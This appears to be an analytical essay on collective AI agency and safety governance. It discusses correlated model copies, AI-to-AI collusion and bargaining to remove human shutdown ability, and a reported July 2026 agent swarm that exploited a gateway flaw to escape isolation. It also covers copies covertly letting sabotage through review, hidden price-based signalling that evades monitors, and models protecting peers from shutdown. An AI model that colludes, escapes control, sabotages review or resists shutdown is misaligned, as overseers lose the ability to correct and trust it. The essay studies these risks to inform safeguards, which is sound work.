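The problem first came up in courts. In an example from *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, one accepts only the second, and one accepts neither. The judges order a retrial if they vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground separately.

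Critics doubt that any of this gives groups minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes an empirical test of the argument and concludes that the dilemma is about how to design institutions, because people expect more consistency from a person than from a voting system. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the formal conditions behind List and Pettit's argument do not describe how groups reach judgements or how they should reach them.

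Members can also vote strategically. Agent B could save the database by falsely claiming that there is no backup. The majority would then reject P. An observer who treated the group as one agent would conclude that it believed there was no backup, although two of its three members thought there was one. To explain the vote, the observer would have to look at B individually.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a more basic objection from the philosopher Manuel Velasquez. He argues that only individual people really have intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and that a company merely behaves as if it had intentions. This objection does little to distinguish a group of AI systems from a single one, since it is also unclear whether a single AI system is conscious. And a system could take power even if it only behaved as if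 it wanted to.

Part of the dilemma remains useful for assessing risk despite these objections. Even a tester who knew exactly what each of the three agents believed about the database couldn't say whether the group would delete it without also knowing how they voted.

### A test based on prediction

List treats successful prediction as evidence that a group has beliefs and goals. Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond make prediction itself the test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They compare a detailed causal model, which includes every member, with a simpler one in which a single agent replaces the group. The group counts as one agent if the simple model still gives the right answer after someone changes the circumstances. In simplified notation, the condition is

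τ(Low(y)) = High(ω(y))

Here y is a change, such as a new reward for one of the members, and Low(y) is the outcome the detailed model predicts after that change. The function ω translates the change into the simple model's terms, and High gives the simple model's prediction. The function τ translates the detailed outcome into the same terms, and the two results must match for every change that ω covers. The single agent in the simple model must also act rationally, for example by always choosing whatever best serves its goal.

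Without a further condition, even a rock could count as an agent with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and his co-authors therefore look for agents that change their policy when circumstances change. A thermostat doesn't do this. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members all have fixed policies like this can't form an agent that adapts.

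One of their examples is a common design for software that learns by trial and error. It has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to be accurate. Neither is trying to get the reward. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 70% of the time. An accurate critic predicts this, so the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the two rates, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A. Treating the two parts as one reward-seeking agent still predicts all of this correctly.

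The actor and critic together therefore have a goal that neither has alone. They also have an incentive to interfere with whatever produces the reward, and an analyst who studied each one's incentives separately would miss it.

In another example, 1,000 simulated citizens across five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared these predictions with the assumption that pollution would stay the same.

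| How each country decides | Change in prediction error from treating it as one agent |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

The citizens were the same in each case, so how closely a country behaved like one agent depended on how it made decisions. But these are small, idealised models, and the 95% result is unsurprising because that voting method makes a country mathematically equivalent to a single agent.

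Nobody has yet applied the test to a real swarm. Jørgensen and his co-authors suggest using it on debates in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a person find the truth. If the debaters were secretly working towards a shared goal, the debate would no longer protect the person from being misled.

### What copies share

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge and dispositions. They then receive different instructions, read different messages and remember different things. Having the same weights therefore doesn't guarantee that they have the same goal. If two copies play chess against each other, for example, each will try to win.

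They do make the copies' mistakes correlated. Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average judgement of N copies is then only as reliable as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent judges. If r is 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent judges. If r is 0.1, they are worth about nine, and no number of extra copies can raise this above ten. A company that asks a hundred copies to check a plan may therefore get much less assurance than it expects. The same correlation makes it more informative to test one copy, since its faults are likely to be faults of the others too.

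Even agents with the same goal may fail to act as one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* gives an example in which two agents each choose between two options, which could be an old and a new file format. Each agent gets 1 point if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if their formats don't match. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format.

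The pair would act as one agent if each assumed the other would adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and his co-authors think such differences in reasoning may matter particularly for AI agents that deal with copies of themselves or can inspect each other's parameters. A copy has good reason to expect another copy to reach the same conclusion, even if they can't communicate.

The ten firms that each gained by handing decisions to AI show how much this could matter. Each firm gained 0.8 from its own handover and lost 0.2 from each of the other nine. Now suppose copies of one model make the choice for all ten firms, and one copy's decision to hand over makes it more likely, by a probability of c, that each of the others does the same. From that copy's point of view, handing over is worth

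0.8 − (9 × 0.2 × c) = 0.8 − 1.8c

This is negative if c is above about 0.44. Sufficiently similar copies could therefore escape the trap without an agreement or a single message.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some would say a copy should ignore the correlation and hand over anyway, because its choice doesn't cause the others' choices. Others would say it should take the correlation into account, because if it holds back, it can expect the rest to hold back too. How AI systems reason in such cases may depend on their training. Different instructions would weaken the correlation, since a copy working for a firm close to bankruptcy might decide differently from one working for a rich competitor.

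What helps the ten firms could harm a company that uses one copy to check another's work. The copy writing the code might hide sabotage where only another copy would think to overlook it, and the reviewing copy might let it through. Because the two wouldn't need to agree on this beforehand, the company couldn't detect it by reading their messages to each other.

How many agents a group of AI systems contains depends on why we are counting. A thousand copies of one system can do a thousand jobs at once, but as reviewers they may be only as useful as a few independent ones. If the copies work for a thousand rival customers, they may also have a thousand conflicting goals.

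### Would AI systems side with each other?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect that having powerful AI systems watch one another will fail to control them once they are capable enough. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent even if people tried to play them off against each other, because they could reason about each other's code.

The argument holds even if the systems have different goals. Suppose two equally strong AI systems could fight over resources worth 100, and the fight would destroy 20. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each would get 40 on average. If they split the resources evenly without fighting, each would get 50. Such a deal would attract systems with almost any two goals that need resources, and Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that most goals need them. Both systems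 might also gain by removing people's ability to switch them off. People could offer a deal too, but they may have little that the systems couldn't take, and no way to check by inspection that the systems would keep their word.

The main difficulty with this argument is that the systems might not be able to trust each other. Suppose one of them is improving faster and would have a 75% chance of winning a fight next year. The weaker system could then expect only 20 from a fight, so the stronger one would have no reason to give it much more than that. The weaker system would therefore do better to fight now, for an expected 40, unless the stronger one could bind itself to an even split. It might be able to if each system could read the other's code and be sure what it would do. But even developers can't yet read a system's goals from its weights, so another AI might not be able to either. Copies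 would find it easier, since each could learn a good deal about the other by examining itself.

A plot against people would also have to stay secret. If ten systems each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there would be a 35% chance that none of them would. With a hundred systems, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. But if the hundred systems were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would be 90%. Using different models is therefore a much better safeguard than using more copies, provided the models have different faults and someone reads the reports.

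Yudkowsky's argument is weaker the better aligned some of the systems are. An AI that wants what its operator wants has no reason to join a plot against people, and misaligned systems would have to hide from it or defeat it. Even misaligned systems might prefer to help people against a competitor. The argument is strongest if nearly all advanced systems are misaligned, which Yudkowsky expects because developers use similar training methods.

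Direct evidence that AI systems would cooperate is limited. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown without being told to, but protecting another model in a test is much easier than agreeing how to divide the world. Still, people would not necessarily be safe if AI systems fought each other, because the fighting could kill them whichever side won.

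### A hive or a tribe?

Descriptions of the July swarm differ on how united it was. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 research agenda, compares a swarm to a colony of bees. Bees divide their work without orders from the queen, and everything they do serves the survival and reproduction of the hive. Krueger says they have a "hivemind", or "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

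Michael Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, thinks "swarm" is the wrong word and "tribe" is a better one. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, as ants do when they follow a scent. Removing a leader is therefore unlikely to stop a swarm, but a few compromised members can mislead the rest. In a tribe, members copy their peers, admire and imitate those with prestige, and preserve customs from the past. Morris sees all of these tribal behaviours in the July attack. The agents had commands such as HOLD and VETO, some made sacrifices for the group, and they created identity badges when impostors began posting fake messages.

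The two comparisons lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | If the group is like a hive | If the group is like a tribe |
|---|---|---|
| Start two groups of copies that have no contact | They behave in much the same way | They develop different customs |
| Delete the group's shared records | It soon carries on as before | It loses its rules and has to rebuild them |
| Ask members to make a sacrifice | They do so readily | They need persuasion or pressure |

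The July evidence is mixed. Different agents independently created message boards and personal mailboxes, which suggests that the shared model produced similar behaviour without shared customs. But the reluctant volunteer apparently kept its promise only under pressure from a peer, and the agent that restored a missing file followed precedent, which looks more like how a tribe behaves. A reasonable guess is that the model explains how these groups begin, and that their records explain more of their behaviour as time passes.

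Morris goes further and claims that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community and developed culture in the same steps as early humans. The agents' written reasoning shows that they took the group into account, but not that they were conscious of anything. They had learned from a huge amount of human writing about promises, vetoes and sacrifice, so they may have been reusing human customs. Their resemblance to early humans is therefore weak evidence that they reinvented those customs.

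A tribe need not be a group agent, because the beliefs and goals may still belong to its individual members. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) draws a related contrast between List and Pettit's theory and an evolutionary account, based on Michael Tomasello's work, of how individuals came to synchronise their intentions. By List's standard, the July attack seems closer to a strike than to a company. Nearly all the agents that joined it wanted to learn about the scorer for their own reasons, so one can explain most of what they did without attributing a goal to the group itself. The rules on ownership and vetoes might have been the start of something more like a company.

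### Which disagreements are only about words?

Suppose two people agree about everything the July agents did and would have done if the tasks, model or message board had been different. One calls the swarm a single agent and the other calls it 700 agents with the same habits. Both would expect the same things from the next swarm and could take the same precautions, so they disagree only about how to use the word "agent".

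Supporters of the single-system view could therefore win the argument by defining any group that pursues a goal as one system. Even the production web might then count as one system. A model that treats it as a single agent seeking production might predict quite well that, if regulators blocked one way of expanding production, the companies would find another. But the single-system view would lose one of its main practical attractions, which is that developers can test a system before releasing it, because nobody can do that with an economy.

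Other disagreements are factual and would remain however people used the word "agent". People can disagree about how well tests of one copy predict what a thousand will do together, and about how similar the copies' choices remain once they have different tasks. They can also disagree about whether AI systems from rival companies could make deals that they trusted, which probably matters most for plans that rely on AI systems to watch each other.

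A group also looks more like one agent if it can keep its aim while its members change. A company can pursue the same strategy for decades after its founders leave. If a swarm could do the same, shutting down particular agents would not stop it. The July message board kept going as some agents finished and others joined, but the attack faded after many of the agents stopped at once. If a group's records survived such an interruption, and new members read them and took up the old plan, it would be much harder to treat the group as just many copies.

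## What does each view recommend, and do the recommendations conflict?

The single-system view leads to recommendations about the model itself. Developers should train it to have goals people would accept, test it before release, and learn to read its goals from its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. If they can't show that a model is safe, they should stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could show this for a superintelligence built with present methods, so they want a halt now.

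Most supporters of the collective view also want this work. Their own proposals concern the setting in which agents interact, an area where researchers have done much less testing.

### Markets with guarded borders

*Distributional AGI Safety* has the most detailed plan. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade their services inside a controlled market. The researchers expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes, so they arrange 27 safeguards in four layers.

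| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | The rules under which agents trade | An agent pays a deposit before a risky job and loses it if it acts maliciously or carelessly |
| Safety of each agent | What an agent needs before it may enter | Authorised people can stop it, along with any work it has passed to other agents |
| Monitoring | Dangers that the rules missed | Overseers keep some alarm thresholds secret, so agents can't stay just below them |
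| Regulation | Law and institutions outside the market | Insurers charge more for riskier agents |

Most of the new ideas are in market design. Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legally verified owner. Agents would also pay for harm they do to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity suddenly jumped, as they do on stock exchanges during a crash.

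The plan works best if the layers fail for different reasons. If each layer misses one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one attack in a hundred can defeat every layer at once, perhaps by corrupting the transaction record they all use, then about one in a hundred succeeds, however good the separate layers are. Tomašev and colleagues similarly worry that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture the market's central machinery and switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons.

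Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies by whether someone designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that without intervention, a vast agent economy will arise by accident and be closely connected to the human one, so a crash among the agents could spread to the human economy. Sealing off the agent economy would prevent this, but they accept that it would also make it useless, since the agents couldn't do anything in the outside world, such as book a hotel.

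The compromise is a semi-permeable economy. Agents might have their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. Information would enter only through approved gateways, and a person would check important outputs before they took effect. But no company could create such a border alone, because one that sealed off its own agents might lose business to companies that didn't.

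The July attack tested this kind of border, although in an OpenAI evaluation rather than a market. According to OpenAI's account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the gateway itself, a cache proxy that passes on requests for files and keeps copies of the results. From there they reached a machine with internet access.

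Human checkers would also struggle with the volume. One person spending a minute on each of the July agents' 70,000 messages and files would need about 146 eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable group might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers, and that many of their measures still need development. They haven't tested the four layers together.

### Rules with penalties

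*Institutional AI* argues that an instruction such as "do not collude" carries no penalty for disobedience, and proposes a framework that adds one. Public rules set out what agents may not do, one program monitors their actions, and another moves offenders between states such as active, fined and suspended. This doesn't require knowing what the agents are thinking.

A penalty deters an agent if it costs more than the agent could gain by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches only a fraction p of violations, the condition becomes

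p × penalty > gain

Each of the ten firms gained 0.8 by handing over a decision, so a penalty of 1 would be enough if the monitor caught every firm. If it caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 3.2.

A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, tested the framework in a simulated market. Two AI agents ran rival firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the agents decided how much of each product to make, and higher output lowered the price. They could see the market's recent history but exchanged no messages.

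Such firms can earn more by dividing the market. Suppose two firms can both sell two products, each product's price is 100 minus the total number of its units for sale, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the firms competed, each would sell 30 units of each product at a price of 40 and earn 1,800 a round. If each firm took one product for itself, it would sell 45 units at a price of 55 and earn 2,025 a round.

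The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions, and scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71% |
| A written ban in the agents' instructions | 3.02 | 69% |
| Rules with monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 24% |

Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs without rules to 5.6% of runs with penalties. The penalties, from mildest to most severe, were a warning, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and temporary suspension. Firms could also earn credits by competing again. Collusion fell in all six pairings of models, including three between models from different developers.

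But the score measured how far the firms had divided the market, which was also one of the things the monitor checked for. In the example above, the firms could instead each cut their output of both products from 30 units to 22.5. The price would still rise to 55 and each firm would still earn 2,025, but the score would show no collusion because each firm would have half of both markets. The monitor might have detected this, since it also checked for firms that moved in step. The experiment therefore shows that penalties can suppress the behaviour they target, but it is weaker evidence that the firms stopped colluding altogether.

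Fines also deter only agents that care about what they would lose. An agent that wants power outside the market might accept a fine to get it, although the framework is meant to work whatever the agents' goals are. Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that would end their runs, so a threat of suspension would hardly have stopped them. Such institutions seem better suited to obedient agents whose competition causes harm than to a misaligned system that wants to escape.

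### Can developers train AI to cooperate?

Developers mostly train and test models in environments that don't react to what the models do. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that this will produce systems that do their tasks well and still cause collective failures. They imagine three rival booking services in San Francisco whose AI systems make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner even though the fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

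A test based on last year's bookings would have missed this problem, because nobody was responding to phantom reservations then. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want dynamic tests, in which the other participants change their strategies in response to the model. Such tests are hard to design because the participants have to adapt realistically and the results have to be comparable across models.

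They don't think adding cooperation to a model's list of skills would be enough. By cooperation they mean the process through which people, institutions and AI systems settle on one of several possible arrangements, some much worse than others. They want developers to design institutions alongside models, and to build systems that keep people's skills in use. Otherwise, for example, radiologists who rely on AI might lose the ability to catch its mistakes.

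One objection is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system has to act among people, companies and other software, so its developers will have to deal with these interactions after release if they don't do so before. This reply is convincing for any system that others can respond to, but less so for one so far ahead that no response would matter, which is the case that most worries supporters of the single-system view.

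Their paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. They mention recent work in which competition between groups led AI agents to cooperate, but point out that the agents played a repeated game with known partners and fixed rules. Researchers already expected cooperation to emerge under those conditions.

### Agreements on pace

None of these proposals would stop developers and states from racing each other. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*).

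The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the reason in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories disagreed about what to do. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools for slowing down voluntarily before the government stepped in.

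On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes his proposal as three escalating steps. In the first, independent evaluators from organisations such as METR would have much the same access as employees to a company's systems, training and safety practices. The later steps are coordination between companies and then between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

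Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to verify the results, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the 308-word accord set no deadlines or penalties and required less than the companies had publicly called for.

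In early December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments could make accidents less likely, but they don't limit the speed of development. The auditor also wouldn't necessarily have the kind of access that Amodei proposed for evaluators.

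Holland & Knight warn that if companies went further and agreed to slow down, US antitrust law could treat the agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the companies might need the government's involvement or a new law.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues suggest a narrower kind of pacing. They would set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and his colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, so they concentrate on preparations that would be useful anyway. One such preparation is technology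 that lets parties check each other's compliance without trusting each other. Rival states would need this most, since no higher authority could enforce their promises.

A company can slow down by itself for a while. OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the Astra model after the July attack. But it paused because its own safeguards had failed, so its competitors had no reason to wait.

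### Does better cooperation make collusion easier?

To cooperate, agents have to recognise their partners, make promises and punish those who break them. Trivedi and colleagues list repeated dealings, identifiable partners, reputation and punishment among the conditions under which cooperation evolves, but the same conditions also sustain cartels.

In the market example, each firm earns 2,025 a round if both hold back output. A firm that secretly produced more could earn about 2,278 once. If the other firm then went back to competing permanently, the cheat would lose 225 in every later round. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of another round is always above about 53%.

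If the firms were anonymous and rarely met, the cartel would collapse, but so would many useful agreements. This is a problem for the controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, because permanent identities would help investigators trace a harmful deal to the agents' owners but would also help the agents keep the deal going.

Trivedi and colleagues avoid the conflict by definition. They count an arrangement as cooperation only if it helps society reach good outcomes, and they accept that this may require individuals to compete. But a developer still has to build an agent that keeps good promises and refuses to make bad ones. One approach is to let agents make deals only where the people who would bear the cost can see them and object. Companies could also treat different jobs differently. Agents that share a task need to know and trust each other, whereas an agent that reviews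 code does not need to know who wrote it, and can't easily return a favour if it doesn't know. (Copies of one model might still recognise their own style.)

An agreement on pace raises the same problem for people. It would be a deal between competitors to produce less, and antitrust authorities would need a way to permit it without also permitting an ordinary cartel.

### Does cutting off communication help?

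Closing a message board stops agents from copying the cheats on it, and Vaid's experiments suggest that this could have a large effect. But determined agents may find another channel, as the July agents did even though OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

A replacement channel might be much harder to see. *Institutional AI* warns that agents could hide signals in prices, timing or product descriptions. If an agent can choose between two equally good prices for each sale, each choice can carry one bit of information. A thousand sales a day could then carry about 125 characters of text, enough for a short instruction. The firms in the simulated market needed even less communication, since they could divide the products just by watching each other's output.

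An open channel at least leaves a record. Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had discussed it in plain language. Honest agents also need somewhere to report problems, although DeepMind's whistleblowers showed that reporting is of little use if nobody reads the reports in time.

The right choice probably depends on why the agents communicate. An agent that cheats because it happened to see an example may stop when the example is gone, but an agent that goes looking for help is more likely to find a hidden route. Many of the July agents were looking for help because their tasks were impossible. For such agents, it would be safer to provide an official, monitored channel and an honest way to report a broken task. A developer that closes a channel should check whether the agents' actions are still suspiciously well coordinated, because fewer messages could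 mean only that the agents had moved elsewhere.

### One developer or many?

If one developer got so far ahead that the others gave up, the race would end and there would be fewer chances for someone to make a fatal mistake. If, to use a made-up number, each of five developers had an independent 2% chance of releasing a catastrophically misaligned system, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be almost 10%, compared with 2% for a single developer.

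But whoever controlled that developer might use its AI to take power. In this example, a monopoly would be safer only if the chance of this was below about 8%. The 2% might also change, because a developer without competitors could take more care but would have nobody to expose its mistakes.

This conflict also arises within the single-system view. Someone who fears a single misaligned system has a reason to want fewer developers, but also a reason to want several, since a dominant developer's system would face the least opposition if it turned out to be misaligned. Trivedi and colleagues similarly argue that if there is only one system and its alignment is slightly wrong, there is nothing else to correct it.

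Tomašev and colleagues would inspect, and perhaps tax, any agent, owner or group of agents that gained too much power or computing capacity. Fist and colleagues rule out regulation that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, the White House accord could have that effect if it became law, because its signatories already have the safety teams and auditors it requires, while smaller developers would have to start paying for them. The commentary treats the large companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. That may be unfair to their motives, but small developers would face the same costs either way.

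An agreement on the pace of AI development could slow the race without favoring any one developer. It would also have to bind developers outside the group that first agreed to it, or they could overtake its members. Rules that apply only above a certain level of capability or computing power would cover the outsiders that pose a danger and spare most small companies.

### One well-tested model or several?

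Different models are less likely than copies of one model to fail together, but someone has to test each of them.

Suppose testers have 100 days and every model has one serious hidden flaw. If they spend all 100 days on one model, they have a 10% chance of missing its flaw. If they spend 20 days on each of five models, and each day of testing has the same chance of finding a flaw that is still hidden, they have a 63% chance of missing the flaw in any particular model.

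| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one flaw survives testing | 10% | 99% |
| Chance that every model in use is flawed | 10% | 10% |

Using five models looks much worse in the first row and no better in the second. Its advantage is that five different flaws are unlikely to cause the same mistake at the same time.

Whether this advantage outweighs the drawbacks depends on the job. If any one agent could cause a disaster alone, perhaps because it controls part of a power grid, a single well-tested model is safer. If the agents' job is to review a plan and any of them can stop it, several models are safer, since a harmful plan would go ahead only if all five missed the harm. A company could therefore use its best-tested model to act and different models to check its work.

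The advantage would be smaller if models from different developers had similar flaws, which is quite possible because developers train their models on much of the same text, using similar methods. The cost of testing each model would stay the same.

### Where the two views agree

Supporters of either view can endorse work on aligning individual models. Such work makes up much of the second layer of Tomašev and colleagues' plan, and that layer also includes interpretability and a reliable way to stop an agent. To stop a swarm, the people in charge would need to be able to stop all the copies and everything the copies had passed on to others. If the agents were spread across several companies, those companies would need a shared procedure for doing this.

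Both views also give reasons to test groups before release, whether a swarm is seen as many agents or as a single misaligned system. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* proposes that companies test how different models interact and publish the results, much as they now publish a "model card" on each new model's traits and performance. Its example is a fictional disaster in 2028, when a minor bug takes down a major internet provider. Customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere, other providers' agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock them out, and electricity demand surges so much that the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Each agent does its job, so testing any one of them alone would probably reveal nothing wrong.

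Companies may be reluctant to share the data that such tests need, so governments might have to require the tests. A common system of identities for agents would also help investigators trace either one rogue system or a chain of reactions among many, but it would make some collusion easier to sustain.

More time would help both alignment researchers and the people designing institutions, which may be why "Pacing the Frontier" attracted signatories who agreed on little else. Placing evaluators inside the companies looks like the easiest first step. They could examine both single models and groups of them, and a company can let them in without waiting for its competitors or risking an antitrust case.

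## How should effort be divided between single systems and groups?

Evaluators could examine both models and groups, but they have limited time, and funders have limited money. How best to divide it depends partly on how large each risk is. Let s be the chance that one misaligned system causes an existential catastrophe, and let c be the chance that a group causes one if no single system has done so. The total risk is

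s + (1 − s) × c

The table works this out for two sets of made-up numbers.

| | Total risk | Total after halving s | Total after halving c |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10%, c = 20% | 28% | 24% | 19% |
| s = 40%, c = 5% | 43% | 24% | 41.5% |

In this model, halving the larger number always does more good than halving the smaller one. A high s also makes work on groups less valuable, because that work only matters if no single system causes a catastrophe first. In the second row, the chance of avoiding a single-system catastrophe is only 60%.

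Funders rarely get to choose between halving s and halving c, though. One problem may be harder than the other, or so many people may already be working on it that another grant would add little. In the first row, a grant would have to cut s by 2.25 times as large a percentage as c to do the same good. In the second row, it would have to cut c by almost 13 times as large a percentage as s. It can therefore make sense to fund work on the smaller risk if that risk is much easier to reduce, but the difference would have to be far greater in the second row.

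### Where the model fails

The model treats s and c as separate, but alignment research may change both. People who could trust their AI advisers might find it easier to negotiate and to check that others were keeping their promises, which would lower c. But they might also hand more decisions to AI, which could raise c.

Suppose alignment research halves s in the first row. If it also lowers c from 20% to 15%, the total falls to about 19%, about the same as if c were halved directly. If c instead rises to 25%, the total is almost 29%, slightly higher than before the research. The benefit disappears once c reaches about 24%. In the second row, c would have to rise from 5% to almost 29% to cancel the benefit. So the worry that alignment encourages too much delegation matters most to people who think s is fairly low.

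Work on groups can lower s too, since an agreement to slow down AI development would give developers more time to align their models.

Some disasters don't fit the model well. A catastrophe caused by a swarm of misaligned copies could count under either s or c, and deliberate misuse by people belongs under neither. Sienicki and Sienicki argue against combining different routes to catastrophe in one universal equation. They also warn that someone who blocks one route can conclude little about the overall risk without checking for other routes and shared weaknesses. For example, if the same understaffed regulator is the last defence against both kinds of catastrophe, s and c are both high for the same reason, and hiring more inspectors would lower both.

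### Critch's ranking of research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas out of 10. One score was for how much new work in the area would help prevent an existential catastrophe. Another was for neglect, meaning how far technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. He called the scores entirely subjective, and they describe the field as it was in 2020.

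| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect he expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain how a model reaches its outputs | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Hold AI systems and their makers responsible | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | Combine many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
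| Fairness | Stop AI from treating groups of people unfairly | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop AI from causing unintended changes | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Develop the basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several agents together by trial and error | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Teach AI what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
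| Out-of-distribution robustness | Make AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Although Critch is a leading supporter of the collective view, he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a helpfulness score of only 2. He expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of machines that interact too quickly for people to follow. Even research on cooperation might help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people. Interpretability, which researchers usually apply to one model at a time, tied for the highest score, partly because he thought rival countries could cooperate more easily over AI systems that both understood.

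Critch gave preference learning a low score because companies that wanted products people would use and advertisements people would click on had strong reasons to fund it anyway. He thought that more progress in it, and in alignment generally, would mainly bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties.

He wanted researchers to prepare for what governments and the public would later demand of AI companies. Governments seldom require something that looks impossible. If a method for holding an AI system accountable is ten years away, companies can dismiss the demand for it as unreasonable. Dismissing the demand is harder if researchers have published a method that partly works.

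Critch was right that companies would invest in preference learning, and they now routinely use people's ratings to train chatbots. But his forecast that its neglect would fall to 0 by 2030 looks too optimistic, because an area can attract a lot of money and still make less progress than people need. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want a model that did what its staff intended, and copies of its research model still broke into Hugging Face.

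### Does alignment have to come first?

Several readers replied that other safety work depends on alignment. One of them, Nisan, gave the example of an AI that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third person. Nisan argued that nobody could build it without first knowing how to make an AI do what one person wants. Another reader, Daniel Filan, thought solving alignment was necessary but not sufficient for existential safety.

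Paul Christiano argued that if researchers could align an AI with one person, existing institutions could do much of the rest. A company could use the same methods to make an AI serve the company, and AI systems representing different people could deal with each other in markets or democracies. He agreed that many institutions needed improvement, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them. (He and Critch continued this argument the next year, when Critch published his post on multipolar failure.)

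They also disagreed about whether reliability research makes released products any safer. Suppose a company will release a delivery robot once it fails on fewer than one trip in a thousand. Better research lets the company release it sooner, but the robot still fails about once in a thousand trips. Critch thought most companies behaved roughly like this. Christiano expected them to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better research would make robots more reliable at release. If Critch is right, reliability research does little to lower s.

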